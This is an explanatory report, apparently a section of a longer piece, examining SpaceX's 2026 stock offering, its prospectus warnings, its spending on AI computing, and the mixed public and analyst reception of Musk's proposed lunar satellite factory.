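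SpaceX made its registration public on 20 May, according to Quartr's *Space Exploration Technologies (SPCX) investor relations material* (2026). The amended version of 1 June still left the price and number of shares blank, as companies usually do until the last moment. SpaceX went public on Nasdaq on 12 June (Nusca, 2026), selling shares at $135 each, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). That price valued the company at about $1.77 trillion, over 40% more than its $1.25 trillion valuation when it combined with xAI four months earlier.

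The offering raised $85.7 billion after fees. Most of the increase over the original $75 billion probably came from the banks' option to buy extra shares, since such options are usually for 15% more. The new shareholders received only about 5% of the company. The share price rose 19% on the first day, Fortune (2026) reported, but by early August it had fallen below $135.

### What the prospectus promises

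SpaceX divides its business into three parts: Space, which launches rockets; Connectivity, which is mostly Starlink; and AI. In its prospectus, SpaceX lists establishing "the lunar economy" as a growth strategy for Space. The main benefit it describes would go to AI, because SpaceX says a presence on the Moon would enable "terawatt-scale" annual growth in computing. SpaceX also lists manufacturing on the Moon among its future markets.

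These are fairly weak promises. A "growth strategy" is something a company intends to try, and a "future market" is one it thinks might someday have customers. SpaceX does not commit to a date, budget or first product for the lunar factory. "Terawatt-scale" is also far less than the 500 to 1,000 terawatts a year in Musk's February memo.

### A $28.5 trillion market without the Moon

SpaceX told investors that its "total addressable market", meaning all the money customers might spend on a type of product, whoever sells it, was $28.5 trillion. SpaceX would collect the full amount only if it had no competitors and every possible customer bought. The figure is not far below the US economy's annual output of $30.8 trillion, and AI makes up nearly $23 trillion of the addressable market, according to Wall (2026), in *SpaceX could make $500 billion in 2028*.

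The estimate appears to include no lunar revenue. SpaceX describes manufacturing on the Moon as a future market, separate from those it already serves. It names 41 outside reports and data sources for its market and industry figures. They cover data centers, broadband, mobile phones, business jets, merchant ships and the existing space economy, and none has a title about lunar industry. The closest is probably a US government report on servicing, assembly and manufacturing in space.

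Leaving out the Moon makes sense if SpaceX plans to use the factory for its own satellites. Customers would pay for answers from an AI model or for time on a chip, and few would care where the satellite was made. Because the factory would supply the AI market, counting its output separately would count the same money twice.

The estimate implies that SpaceX would need little computing power to serve the market it described. Musk's guess of $30 to $50 per watt was for a year, according to Wall's report of his August talk to staff. At those prices, 460 to 770 gigawatts would bring in the entire $23 trillion. That is less than the terawatt Musk thinks SpaceX could launch from Earth in a single year. If prices fell by 90%, the same spending would buy 5 to 8 terawatts, which rockets from Earth could still just about maintain on Musk's own assumptions. So even an investor who accepted every number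 in the market estimate would have little reason to expect a lunar factory.

SpaceX tells readers of its prospectus "not to give undue weight" to its market figures, some of which come from management's estimates. It also warns, in the prospectus's risk factors, that these estimates may be inaccurate.

### The warnings, and why SpaceX had to write them

SpaceX warns that its work on orbital computing and on lunar and interplanetary industry is at an early stage and "may not achieve commercial viability". It says the plans rely on technologies that are unproven or do not exist yet, and that their timelines may be "difficult or impossible to determine". It also says that any failure or delay in developing Starship, or in flying it often enough, would hold back its growth strategy. AI satellites could fail in the "harsh and unpredictable environment of space", according to the draft Reuters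 saw.

The SEC requires such passages. Every prospectus must discuss the main factors that make the shares "speculative or risky". Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue for their losses if the registration statement contains an important false statement or leaves out something investors needed to know. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable, unless they show that they checked the facts with reasonable care.

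Warnings also protect the company, because US courts often dismiss a lawsuit over a failed forecast if the company clearly explained, next to the forecast, what could go wrong. A vague statement that the future is uncertain does not help much, so lawyers describe the risks of the particular project. These warnings matter more in an initial public offering than at other times, because a 1995 law that protects many predictions by companies that are already public does not cover initial offerings.

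SpaceX's lawyers would have insisted on warnings even if everyone at the company thought the Moon plan was likely to succeed, so the warnings don't show that its managers expect the plan to fail. SpaceX also has to warn investors about Starship, which has since reached orbit.

The warnings are still informative because they must be accurate. Courts have let investors sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened. The warnings also differ between projects. SpaceX described the technology for its plans beyond Earth as nonexistent, which it would have no reason to say of Starlink, with about 10,000 working satellites. This is good evidence that in mid-2026 SpaceX did not have the machines it would need for those plans. The warnings are not useful for judging how likely it is to build them, because the law does not require companies to give a probability.

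Musk's schedules show why SpaceX might want this protection. On 4 August he told analysts that Starship would "probably" be making at least one flight a day within a year. By late October he was promising two flights a week by the end of 2027, which is less than a third of the earlier rate and several months later. A lunar factory would depend on Starship's flight rate and on several machines that nobody has designed, so its timeline is much harder to predict.

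### Where the money is going

The offering's proceeds could easily pay for a start on the Moon. At today's launch price, the launches to deliver the 1,000-tonne factory in the earlier example would cost $10 billion to $35 billion, and SpaceX ended June with $100 billion in cash and securities. Some of that came from a $25 billion bond sale, though SpaceX used part of the bond money to repay a $20 billion loan.

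SpaceX has not announced how much it will spend on the Moon. In December 2025, finance chief Bret Johnsen told employees that a stock offering might pay for four things, including Moonbase Alpha. On the August call, he said the company would "invest aggressively" in Starship, the next Starlink satellites, and AI computing, and he did not include the Moon in that list. Spending on Starship would also help a lunar base, but SpaceX needs the rocket for its satellites anyway.

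The accounts show the same priorities. SpaceX made capital investments of about $18.4 billion between April and June, including $15.8 billion for AI computing. From July to September it invested $19.6 billion, including $16.4 billion for AI, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). That left under $6 billion over six months for launch sites, satellite production, ground stations and everything else. These figures rule out anything like a construction program for a lunar factory, though a small team could still be doing early design work, which would count as research, not capital investment.

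Johnsen said that new spending on computing was earning back its cost in less than a year, which makes ground data centers attractive. A lunar factory would earn nothing until SpaceX had landed it, built it and launched its first satellites, which would take many years. As long as customers pay such high prices for computing on the ground, SpaceX could make unusually high profits by spending the money there instead of on the Moon.

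The August call also weakened the near-term case for moving AI computing into space. Musk had argued in February that AI would outgrow the electricity supply. On the call, he told a Morgan Stanley analyst that SpaceX was aiming for 20 gigawatts of power and cooling on the ground by the end of 2027, and would probably get close to 15. He wanted "far more" power equipment than chips, because the chips cost so much more. Chips were therefore the tighter limit for SpaceX, at least up to 15 or 20 gigawatts. Supplying hundreds of gigawatts on the ground could still be much harder.

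### Who decides

Shareholders who dislike the Moon plan can do little about it. Of SpaceX's two main classes of shares, those sold to the public carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board. SpaceX states in the prospectus that Musk "will be able to control the outcome of matters requiring shareholder approval". His control also lets SpaceX skip some of Nasdaq's corporate governance rules, such as the requirement for a majority of independent directors, and SpaceX said it intended to use such exemptions.

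Musk's control makes the lunar plan more credible in one way, because he could spend a decade on a factory with no revenue and skeptics could not stop him. A chief executive who answered to impatient shareholders could hardly do that. But Musk can also drop or postpone the plan without asking anyone, as he postponed Mars when he put the Moon first, and investors who bought shares because of the Moon cannot hold him to it.

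### "It's going to happen"

SpaceX's head of investor relations, Andrea Williams, opened the August earnings call by saying that the company would make forward-looking statements and that results "could differ materially". She then referred listeners to the risks in the prospectus. A 1995 law gives companies some legal protection for forward-looking statements on calls like this one, provided they give such a warning and say where to find the details. The law does not cover a first stock offering, so Musk could speak more freely in August than SpaceX could in its prospectus.

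Musk brought up lunar factories without being asked about them. Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley had asked Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, why she considered robotics an underappreciated part of the business, and she answered that robots would need a lot of internet bandwidth. Musk then added that satellites are themselves a kind of robot, and moved on to the robots he wants to run factories on the Moon. He said that this "sounds like super sci-fi right now, but it's going to happen", and that it would come "faster than you think".

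That last remark is hard to reconcile with SpaceX's statement, in a prospectus published less than three months earlier, that the timelines might be impossible to determine. Musk offered no new date, design or test result to explain his greater confidence. A Citigroup analyst asked the next question, about capital spending in general, and Johnsen talked about data centers in reply. None of the analysts asked what a lunar factory would cost.

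Kovac misreported part of the plan, writing that the factories would be combined with "solar and radiation-based energy production" on the Moon. In SpaceX's transcript, Musk speaks of "solar and radiator production", meaning the factories would make solar panels and radiators.

The only other discussion of the Moon came near the end, when Williams read a question from many individual shareholders about the lander for NASA's astronauts. Shotwell said the test in Earth orbit on Artemis III would come first, in 2027, followed by an uncrewed cargo flight to the Moon and then a landing with astronauts in 2028. That order also rules out the reported March 2027 landing, because Artemis III will not fly before mid-2027.

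SpaceX was still losing money when Musk made these remarks, with an operating loss of $143 million and a net loss of $541 million for the quarter. The AI business lost $1.257 billion and the Space business lost $542 million, while Starlink's profits covered most of those losses. The Space business, which would be responsible for the lunar economy, lost money mainly because of spending on Starship.

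Musk also told analysts that SpaceX now projected internally that it would reach $1 trillion of revenue in 2030, a year sooner than it had projected before the offering. This is his most ambitious financial target for the decade, and it doesn't depend on the Moon. At $30 to $50 per watt, 20 to 33 gigawatts of computing could earn that much without any revenue from Starlink or rocket launches, and Musk expects to have about 13 gigawatts on the ground by the end of 2027.

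### October's profit came from the ground

SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company on 20 October, for the three months to September. Revenue was $14.6 billion, up 161% from a year earlier, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). By then, SpaceX had renamed its AI business "Super Intelligence".

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
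|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | $2.6 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Connectivity revenue | $4.3 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Space revenue | $1.0 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Operating result | $0.1 billion loss | $2.8 billion profit |
| Net result | $0.5 billion loss | $4.4 billion profit |
| Capital spending | $18.4 billion | $19.6 billion |

AI brought in slightly more revenue than Connectivity and Space combined. Musk had told employees in August that this would probably happen in September, and that AI would make up 99% of the company's value within about five years. Connectivity still made most of the operating profit, at $2.37 billion. AI and Space together made only about $0.4 billion, but they had lost $1.8 billion in the previous quarter. The company's net profit was larger than its operating profit, so at least $1.6 billion of the net profit came from outside its operations.

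The growth in AI revenue came mostly from renting out data centers. SpaceX leases computing capacity to Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, which develop their own models. KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026), a Reuters story, compares this to a cloud provider's business and notes that rivals have overshadowed Grok. In the spring, new contracts for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, SpaceX's two large data center sites, had already added $1.6 billion to the quarter's revenue. The rest of the AI revenue comes from subscriptions and advertising on Grok and X. SpaceX had no AI satellites in orbit, so all the computing it sold was on the ground.

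These results show that SpaceX can build data centers quickly and that customers will pay well for them. Both would help an orbital business, since the same customers might rent computing in space if the price were low enough. But the results don't show whether AI satellites would work, what they would cost, or whether SpaceX could mine, smelt or launch anything from the Moon. The customers could also become competitors. Google is planning its own AI satellites, and Anthropic's models compete with Grok.

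Prices will need to stay high for Musk's forecasts to come true. The AI business's third-quarter revenue equals about $30 billion a year. SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of computing at the end of June and was adding more, so it was earning at most about $22 per watt, including subscriptions and advertising. That is well below Musk's guess of $30 to $50. His guess could still prove right, because it is for newer chips and SpaceX keeps some of its current capacity for training Grok.

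Executives presented the October results in a livestream on X. Wheatley (2026), in *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat*, describes orchestral music, a simulation of the next Starship flight, and a recording of Musk talking about expanding "the scope of consciousness" over images of space and the Moon. Musk then told investors that a merger between SpaceX and Tesla would be a "good idea" and that the two boards had set up a special committee to study it. A merger would matter for the lunar plan because one company would control the rockets, the Optimus robots and part of the chip supply.

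The spending plans Musk and Johnsen gave were for computing on the ground. SpaceX was confident of adding 10 gigawatts of computing in 2027 and would raise capital spending to between $35 billion and $40 billion in the last quarter of 2026, according to 金融界. In August, Johnsen had told analysts to expect spending in each of the next two quarters to be close to the spring's $18.4 billion. The new fourth-quarter figure is about double that. Spending for the third and fourth quarters together comes to between $55 billion and $60 billion, about two-thirds of what the stock offering raised.

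## How the plan was received

People who commented on Musk's lunar factory in 2026 mostly argued about whether it would make money, how long it would take, and whether SpaceX should go to Mars instead. Few of them said the factory was physically impossible. Hardly anyone was neutral. Several of the best-known supporters used to work for SpaceX, and the most prominent critic has campaigned for going to Mars for decades.

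### The case for weak gravity

Patrick Suermann, the Texas A&M professor, who had recently visited Starbase, told Kovac that making things on the Moon wasn't a ludicrous idea. He called the plan "wise" because satellites leaving the Moon would need less fuel. If a lunar factory could match the output of SpaceX's and Tesla's factories on Earth, he said, it could supply orbits near the Moon, low Earth orbit or even Mars at a much lower launch cost.

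Fuel is a very small part of the launch price, but his argument works better if "fuel" means the whole cost of getting off Earth, including the rocket. Even then, the saving may be small. Handmer, who runs the synthetic-fuel company Terraform Industries, estimates that at $500 per kilogram, launch makes up only about 5% of the cost of deploying an AI satellite. A lunar launcher that cost nothing to build or run would therefore save about 5%, or about 1% if launch from Earth fell to $100 per kilogram.

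Handmer thinks building on the Moon would make sense if demand for satellite launches exceeded the supply of rockets and drove prices very high, perhaps to the Space Shuttle's $50,000 per kilogram. By his figures, launch would then be more than 80% of the cost. But he doesn't expect a shortage at one terawatt a year. He estimates that Starship could launch that much from Earth in 67,000 flights, one every eight minutes, using less than a week's worth of the world's oil consumption. The Moon's weak gravity would therefore be a good reason to build there only after SpaceX had filled Earth's launch sites, and Suermann did not discuss whether that would happen.

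### O'Neill's heirs and Musk's old colleagues

The Space Studies Institute, which Gerard O'Neill founded, liked the attention but was irritated by the details. Smith (2026), writing for the institute in *Mass Drivers. Don’t put your eye out, kid*, mocked a "flamboyant rocket guy" and his AI-generated cartoon of a lunar catapult. Three weeks later Smith welcomed the newcomers that SpaceX's stock offering had brought to the subject and published two documents for them. One was O'Neill's 1980 newsletter explaining how a mass driver works, and the other was the first part of the final report to NASA on Mass Driver 2, from the collection of its designer, William Snow. SpaceX's engineers may well find these documents useful, but they describe a machine for throwing small loads of rock rather than launching satellites.

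Sonntag wants the United States to build lunar mass drivers and believes the main obstacle is "the absence of guaranteed demand", since no company will pay for a launcher without customers. He proposes that the government sign long-term contracts for lunar oxygen, water and other materials. SpaceX might not need such contracts, because it would be its own customer. That is an advantage over earlier proposals, but only while building on the Moon costs SpaceX less than launching from Texas.

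Gerut interviewed several people from the space industry after Musk's August earnings call. Jim Cantrell, who was SpaceX's first head of business development and now runs Phantom Space, called the plan "pure insanity" but also "very feasible" and eventually "immensely profitable". He wasn't sure he would live to see it. Cantrell remembers thinking, on a flight home from Moscow 25 years ago, that Musk had lost his mind for wanting to build a rocket from scratch. That is a fair reason not to dismiss Musk now, but a factory on the Moon, unlike a rocket, would be the first of its kind. Cantrell is also unreliable on details. He told Gerut that a text takes about ten minutes to reach the Moon, but the signal takes just over a second.

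Jaret Matthews left SpaceX in 2019 to found Astrolab, which makes lunar rovers. He has a financial interest in the idea, since Astrolab could sell rovers to anyone building on the Moon. He compared the Moon to a new continent, about as large as Africa, where mining would do no ecological harm. But he also warned that electrically charged dust would jump onto solar panels, and that one side of a machine could be freezing while the other was above the boiling point of water. Matthews expects robots to assemble the factory, because human workers would be too expensive and face too much risk. He said a road, a power supply and communications would have to be in place before any factory.

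### Zubrin and the case for Mars

Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer and president of the Mars Society, helped inspire Musk's interest in Mars. Two days after Musk announced the change of focus, Zubrin wrote in an UnHerd essay (2026) that "Musk is making a huge mistake". He developed the argument in March in *Musk Is Enticed by the Lunar Siren* (Quillette, 2026).

Zubrin argues first that the Moon lacks what a growing city would need. He writes that it has no carbon or nitrogen, and almost no water outside the very cold craters near the poles. The soil does contain traces of carbon and nitrogen, but too little to weaken his point much. The Moon also lacks concentrated ores. On Earth, copper averages only 60 parts per million of the crust, and people can mine it because natural processes, many of them involving water, have gathered it into richer deposits. The Moon never had flowing water,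 whereas Mars did and still has plenty of ice and a carbon dioxide atmosphere.

Food would be another problem. Solar flares would force lunar farmers to grow crops underground with electric light. Zubrin calculates that lighting an area the size of Maryland as brightly as the Sun does would take 32,000 gigawatts. (He calls this three times what humanity generates. It is about one and a half times all the energy people use, or nine times their electricity.)

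These objections are strong against the "self-growing city" in Musk's February post, but much weaker against a satellite factory run by robots, which could import its carbon and copper along with its chips, at a cost. Zubrin seems to accept some of this, writing that with "spectacular expenditure" Musk could probably build a giant AI data center on the Moon. Musk, however, proposes only to build the satellites there.

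Zubrin's second objection is that a ship needs more propellant to reach the Moon than to reach Mars. At Mars the ship can use the atmosphere to slow down, so from low Earth orbit its engines have to change its speed by about 4 kilometers per second, compared with 6 for the Moon. A Starship carrying 100 tonnes of cargo would therefore need four tankers for Mars and eight for the Moon. If the ship had to come back empty, he estimates that it would need 14 tankers for the Moon but still four for Mars, where it could make its return propellant from ice and carbon dioxide.

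The arithmetic is right, but a ship can return from Mars on four tankers only if someone has already built a propellant plant there. The comparison also has little to do with AI satellites, since nobody proposes to make them on Mars. The main alternative to the lunar factory is a factory in Texas.

Musk had given his main answer in the post that provoked Zubrin, where he said that the Moon is faster and that work on a Mars city would still begin in five to seven years. The next day he conceded part of the propellant argument. SpacePolicyOnline quotes him as saying ships would keep flying to Mars directly from Earth because fuel is "relatively scarce on the Moon". The Space Review reports that he later suggested that going to the Moon first could bring the Mars city forward.

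Musk has the stronger argument on timing, at least for now. Starship can't carry a heavy load to the Moon or Mars until SpaceX has shown that it can refuel in orbit, so it could not have used the Mars launch window in late 2026 whatever Musk preferred. The next window comes around the start of 2029. Five to seven years from February 2026 is 2031 to 2033, so the new plan would miss perhaps one or two windows. Zubrin has the stronger argument about where people could eventually live without supplies from Earth.

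Zubrin also doubts that computing in space can compete, because solar power there costs far more than on Earth. This is true of solar power stations that beam electricity to the ground, but an AI satellite uses its power on board and sends back only data. If launches fell to Forethought's break-even price, computing in orbit could compete, but the case for the Moon would be weaker. Zubrin also fears that a failed lunar project could bring down Musk's "entire corporate empire", as the march on Moscow ruined Napoleon. That could happen only if SpaceX spent far more on the Moon than it has so far.

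Others who had hoped for Mars were more sad than angry. "I had hoped we'd see humans on Mars in my lifetime," said Colin Philp, president of the British Interplanetary Society, in Noema's *The Mars Delusion*. Casey Dreier, the Planetary Society's head of space policy, wrote in *The Space Advocate* (2026) that the scientific reasons for going to Mars remained strong whatever SpaceX did.

### Why then?

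Musk presented the plan to xAI's staff in the week that the company lost the sixth of its twelve co-founders, counting Musk. The Decoder (2026) reported on 10 February that Tony Wu, who had been responsible for xAI's foundation models, was leaving. Another co-founder left within about a day. SpaceX was also preparing to go public. Given the timing, it was natural to suspect that Musk was trying to draw attention away from the departures.

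The dates rule out the simplest version of this suspicion, because Musk had written about lunar satellite factories on 7 December 2025, two months before Wu left. He also spent most of the February meeting on the reorganization that Bloomberg Government reported, and xAI posted the video publicly, so the company doesn't seem to have been hiding a staffing problem. But departures had begun well before December. Igor Babuschkin, for example, left in August 2025. Musk may therefore have hoped that a grand project would help him keep or recruit engineers.

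If so, it didn't keep the founders from leaving. By mid-March, nine of xAI's eleven co-founders besides Musk had left, according to Fortune (2026), and Musk admitted that the company "was not built right first time around", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). The last two left that month, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Losing them was a serious setback for Grok, but it matters less to the lunar plan, because SpaceX now earns most of its new AI revenue by renting computers to other developers, and the plan's hardest problems are in rocketry, mining and metallurgy.

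The stock offering is a more plausible motive. Rainer Zitelmann, who has written a book on the business of space, argued in RealClearMarkets (2026) that bankers had probably told Musk that Mars sounded too much like science fiction to sell shares. He gave no evidence of what the bankers said, but his theory fits the reaction of one investor, Greg Martin of the brokerage Rainmaker Securities. Martin told Gerut that for an investor "the moon feels much more palatable" than Mars, because the trip takes days instead of months. Zitelmann also considered pressure from NASA, which fears that China will reach the Moon first, but noted that NASA provides no more than 5 to 10% of SpaceX's revenue.

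The timing also fits the idea that SpaceX promoted the factory to raise its share price, since Musk's December post and the finance chief's message about a possible offering came in the same week. If that was the aim, SpaceX made poor use of the factory, because it apparently left lunar revenue out of its $28.5 trillion market estimate and warned buyers that the project might never make money. Musk also kept talking about the factory after the shares were sold, though a chief executive always has reasons to want a high share price. He could easily have believed in the plan and also found it useful, and his motives do not affect its technical feasibility or its cost.

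### Musk's record on schedules

Musk's dates deserve more skepticism than his motives, because anyone can check the dates. On 3 January 2025 he wrote that SpaceX was "going straight to Mars" and that the Moon was a distraction, according to Aerospace News (2026). In late May 2025 he gave Starships a "50-50 chance" of reaching Mars by the end of 2026, as Futurism's *Road to Mars 20-Something* reported, but eight months later he put the Moon first.

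His earlier promises about Mars also failed. Distillations' *The Folly of the Martian Back-Up Plan* (2018) records his promise to send people there in 2024. But SpaceX has done many things that people once doubted, though usually late. Zitelmann's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions* (2026) lists three, all firsts for a private company: reaching orbit with a liquid-fuel rocket it had developed (2008), docking a spacecraft with the International Space Station (2012), and carrying astronauts there (2020). SpaceX also made reusing rockets routine. PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026) counts 165 Falcon 9 flights in 2025 and estimates that the company has reused boosters on 529 of 630 possible occasions.

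| Goal | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First flight of Falcon Heavy, a larger rocket | 2013 (set in 2011) | Flew in February 2018 |
| NASA astronauts to the space station | 2017 (set in 2014) | Flew in May 2020 |
| NASA astronauts to the Moon on Starship | 2024 (set in 2021) | Now planned for 2028 |
| First uncrewed landing on Mars | 2018 (set in 2016) | Not yet attempted |
| First people to Mars | 2024 (set by 2018) | Not yet attempted |

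Ryan Westerdahl, a former SpaceX engineer who now runs the satellite company Turion Space, told Gerut that Musk is "usually off by a few years". That fits the first two rows well, where SpaceX was improving on machines that already existed and eventually succeeded. But the Mars dates have slipped by about a year for every year that has passed.

The first three projects took, or will take if NASA keeps to 2028, about two to three and a half times as long as planned. If Musk's lunar city slipped by the same factor, "less than 10 years" would become 20 to 35 years, putting it between 2046 and 2061. Three cases are too few for a forecast, and this range may be too optimistic because a lunar city has more in common with the Mars landings than with Falcon Heavy.

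### What analysts thought they were buying

Most professional investors seem to have ignored the lunar plan, though they had a financial reason to estimate its value. Shortly before the offering, the investment research firm Morningstar (2026) worked out three scenarios for SpaceX's AI business. Only the best, which it called "Moonshot", came close to justifying the offering price. That scenario required a rapidly reusable Starship and competitive data centers in orbit. Morningstar did not mention a lunar factory as part of it, and discussed making chips on the Moon in a separate section.

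The banks that had sold the shares could publish their opinions from 7 July, and most were enthusiastic. Axios' *Why Wall Street is bullish on SpaceX* (2026) reported that 80% of 21 analysts recommended buying and that their average price target was about $247 a share. Seventeen of the 23 banks in the offering set targets, all above the market price of $160, according to Fortune (2026). Banks that sell a company's shares have reasons to stay on good terms with it, so their enthusiasm is not very surprising.

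| Source | Target per share | Implied value of SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| MoffettNathanson | $131 | $1.7 trillion |
| Stifel, the lowest of the selling banks | $190 | $2.5 trillion |
| Average | $247 | $3.2 trillion |
| Raymond James, the highest | $800 | $10.5 trillion |

The last column scales up SpaceX's $1.77 trillion valuation at the $135 offering price. The research firm MoffettNathanson was the most cautious of these, as SatNews' *MoffettNathanson Initiates Cautious “Neutral” Coverage on Post-IPO SpaceX Valuations* (2026) reported. The Daily Upside adds that the firm called SpaceX's market estimate "absurd" and doubted that there would be enough materials to launch 100 gigawatts of orbital data centers a year by 2029. If the firm is right about the materials, SpaceX won't reach the limits of launching from Earth for a long time.

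Other analysts focused on Starship. Wedbush, quoted by Young and the Invested (2026), wrote that "all of SpaceX's future business runs through Starship". Its examples included the next Starlink satellites, orbital computing and NASA's lunar lander, but not the lunar factory. PitchBook (2026) called refuelling in orbit the "binary capability gate" for flights beyond Earth orbit, meaning that Starship can't make those flights without it. None of these analysts is known to have valued the lunar factory separately.

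Even analysts who believed in the factory had good reason to leave it out of their price targets. Banks usually set these targets for 12 to 18 months ahead, and money that might arrive decades from now is worth little today. If the factory had a one-in-twenty chance of being worth $10 trillion in 25 years, that chance would be worth about $46 billion now, discounted at 10% a year. That is less than 3% of what SpaceX was worth at the offering.

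Joe Gilbert, a portfolio manager at Integrity Asset Management, called SpaceX's stock "a long-dated option on Musk's vision" in The Star's *SpaceX hailed as the next industrial platform* (2026). An option is a right to buy something later at a fixed price, and its owner can lose only the price paid for it. The comparison suits the Moon plan because a small chance of an enormous gain can be worth something. But SpaceX can keep spending profits from its other businesses on the plan for years, whereas an option holder pays only once. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, feared that SpaceX would squander Starlink's profits this way. He was talking about Mars, but the lunar factory raises the same worry. Zitelmann, who quotes Ritter, thinks this fear is absurd because Musk always goes where there is money to be made.

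According to The Daily Upside, Goldman Sachs expects SpaceX to spend more cash than it brings in until 2031, and Morgan Stanley expects this to last until 2035. By those forecasts, SpaceX will need outside money or its reserves for years before it starts paying for anything large on the Moon.

### NASA and the rivals

NASA's leaders have strongly supported a Moon base, but there is no sign that they have endorsed Musk's factory. In March 2026, at an event called Ignition, the agency confirmed that it would drop the Gateway, a planned station in lunar orbit, and develop a base on the surface instead, The Space Review reported. When NASA chose the companies for its cargo deliveries in November, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said it was building the base "mission by mission". He wants the first pieces to be in place before astronauts arrive. NASA declined to comment for Osmonbekov's article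 comparing its plans with SpaceX's.

Blue Origin is developing a way to make solar cells from lunar soil. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, has argued for years that heavy industry should eventually leave Earth. A competitor's spending on the same chemistry is better evidence than praise that the idea is serious. But Blue Origin presents the technology mainly as a way to power work on the Moon, and that market could exist without AI satellites.

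The heads of other AI companies don't seem to have commented publicly on making satellites on the Moon. Google's Project Suncatcher and the wider argument over orbital data centers concern satellites launched from Earth. An executive could be confident about data centers launched from Earth and still see no need for a lunar factory.

### From February to December

In February, writers were amused and a little admiring. Quartz's reporter called the launcher the "most technically legible part of the pitch" and joked that the hardest part of scaling AI would now be "lunar zoning". A Fast Company Middle East writer wanted to see the launcher built but expected to die first (*Here's how Elon Musk's giant moon cannon would actually work*). In *Has Elon Musk given up on Mars?* (2026), the space reporter Eric Berger called the change of focus both "jolting" and "practical". The Space Review acknowledged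 that Musk might be "monomaniacally focused on Mars" again within a year.

Reactions became more critical in April, after Reuters published the warnings from SpaceX's draft prospectus. Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* treated them as an admission, which reads too much into warnings that the law requires. By July, analysts' notes had shifted most of the attention to Starship and orbital computing.

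In October, people were arguing about the tanker flights a Starship Moon landing would need. Phelan (2026), in *NASA Safety Panel Says a Starship Moon Landing Needs 22 Launches*, reported that a panel member had mentioned the figure of 22 almost in passing, and Musk disputed it publicly. Starship had reached orbit in September, and in November SpaceX caught the ship on its return. Both flights gave skeptics a reason to take the cargo deliveries more seriously. SpaceX published no comparable result for the factory or the launcher, and Musk had not shifted his focus back to Mars.
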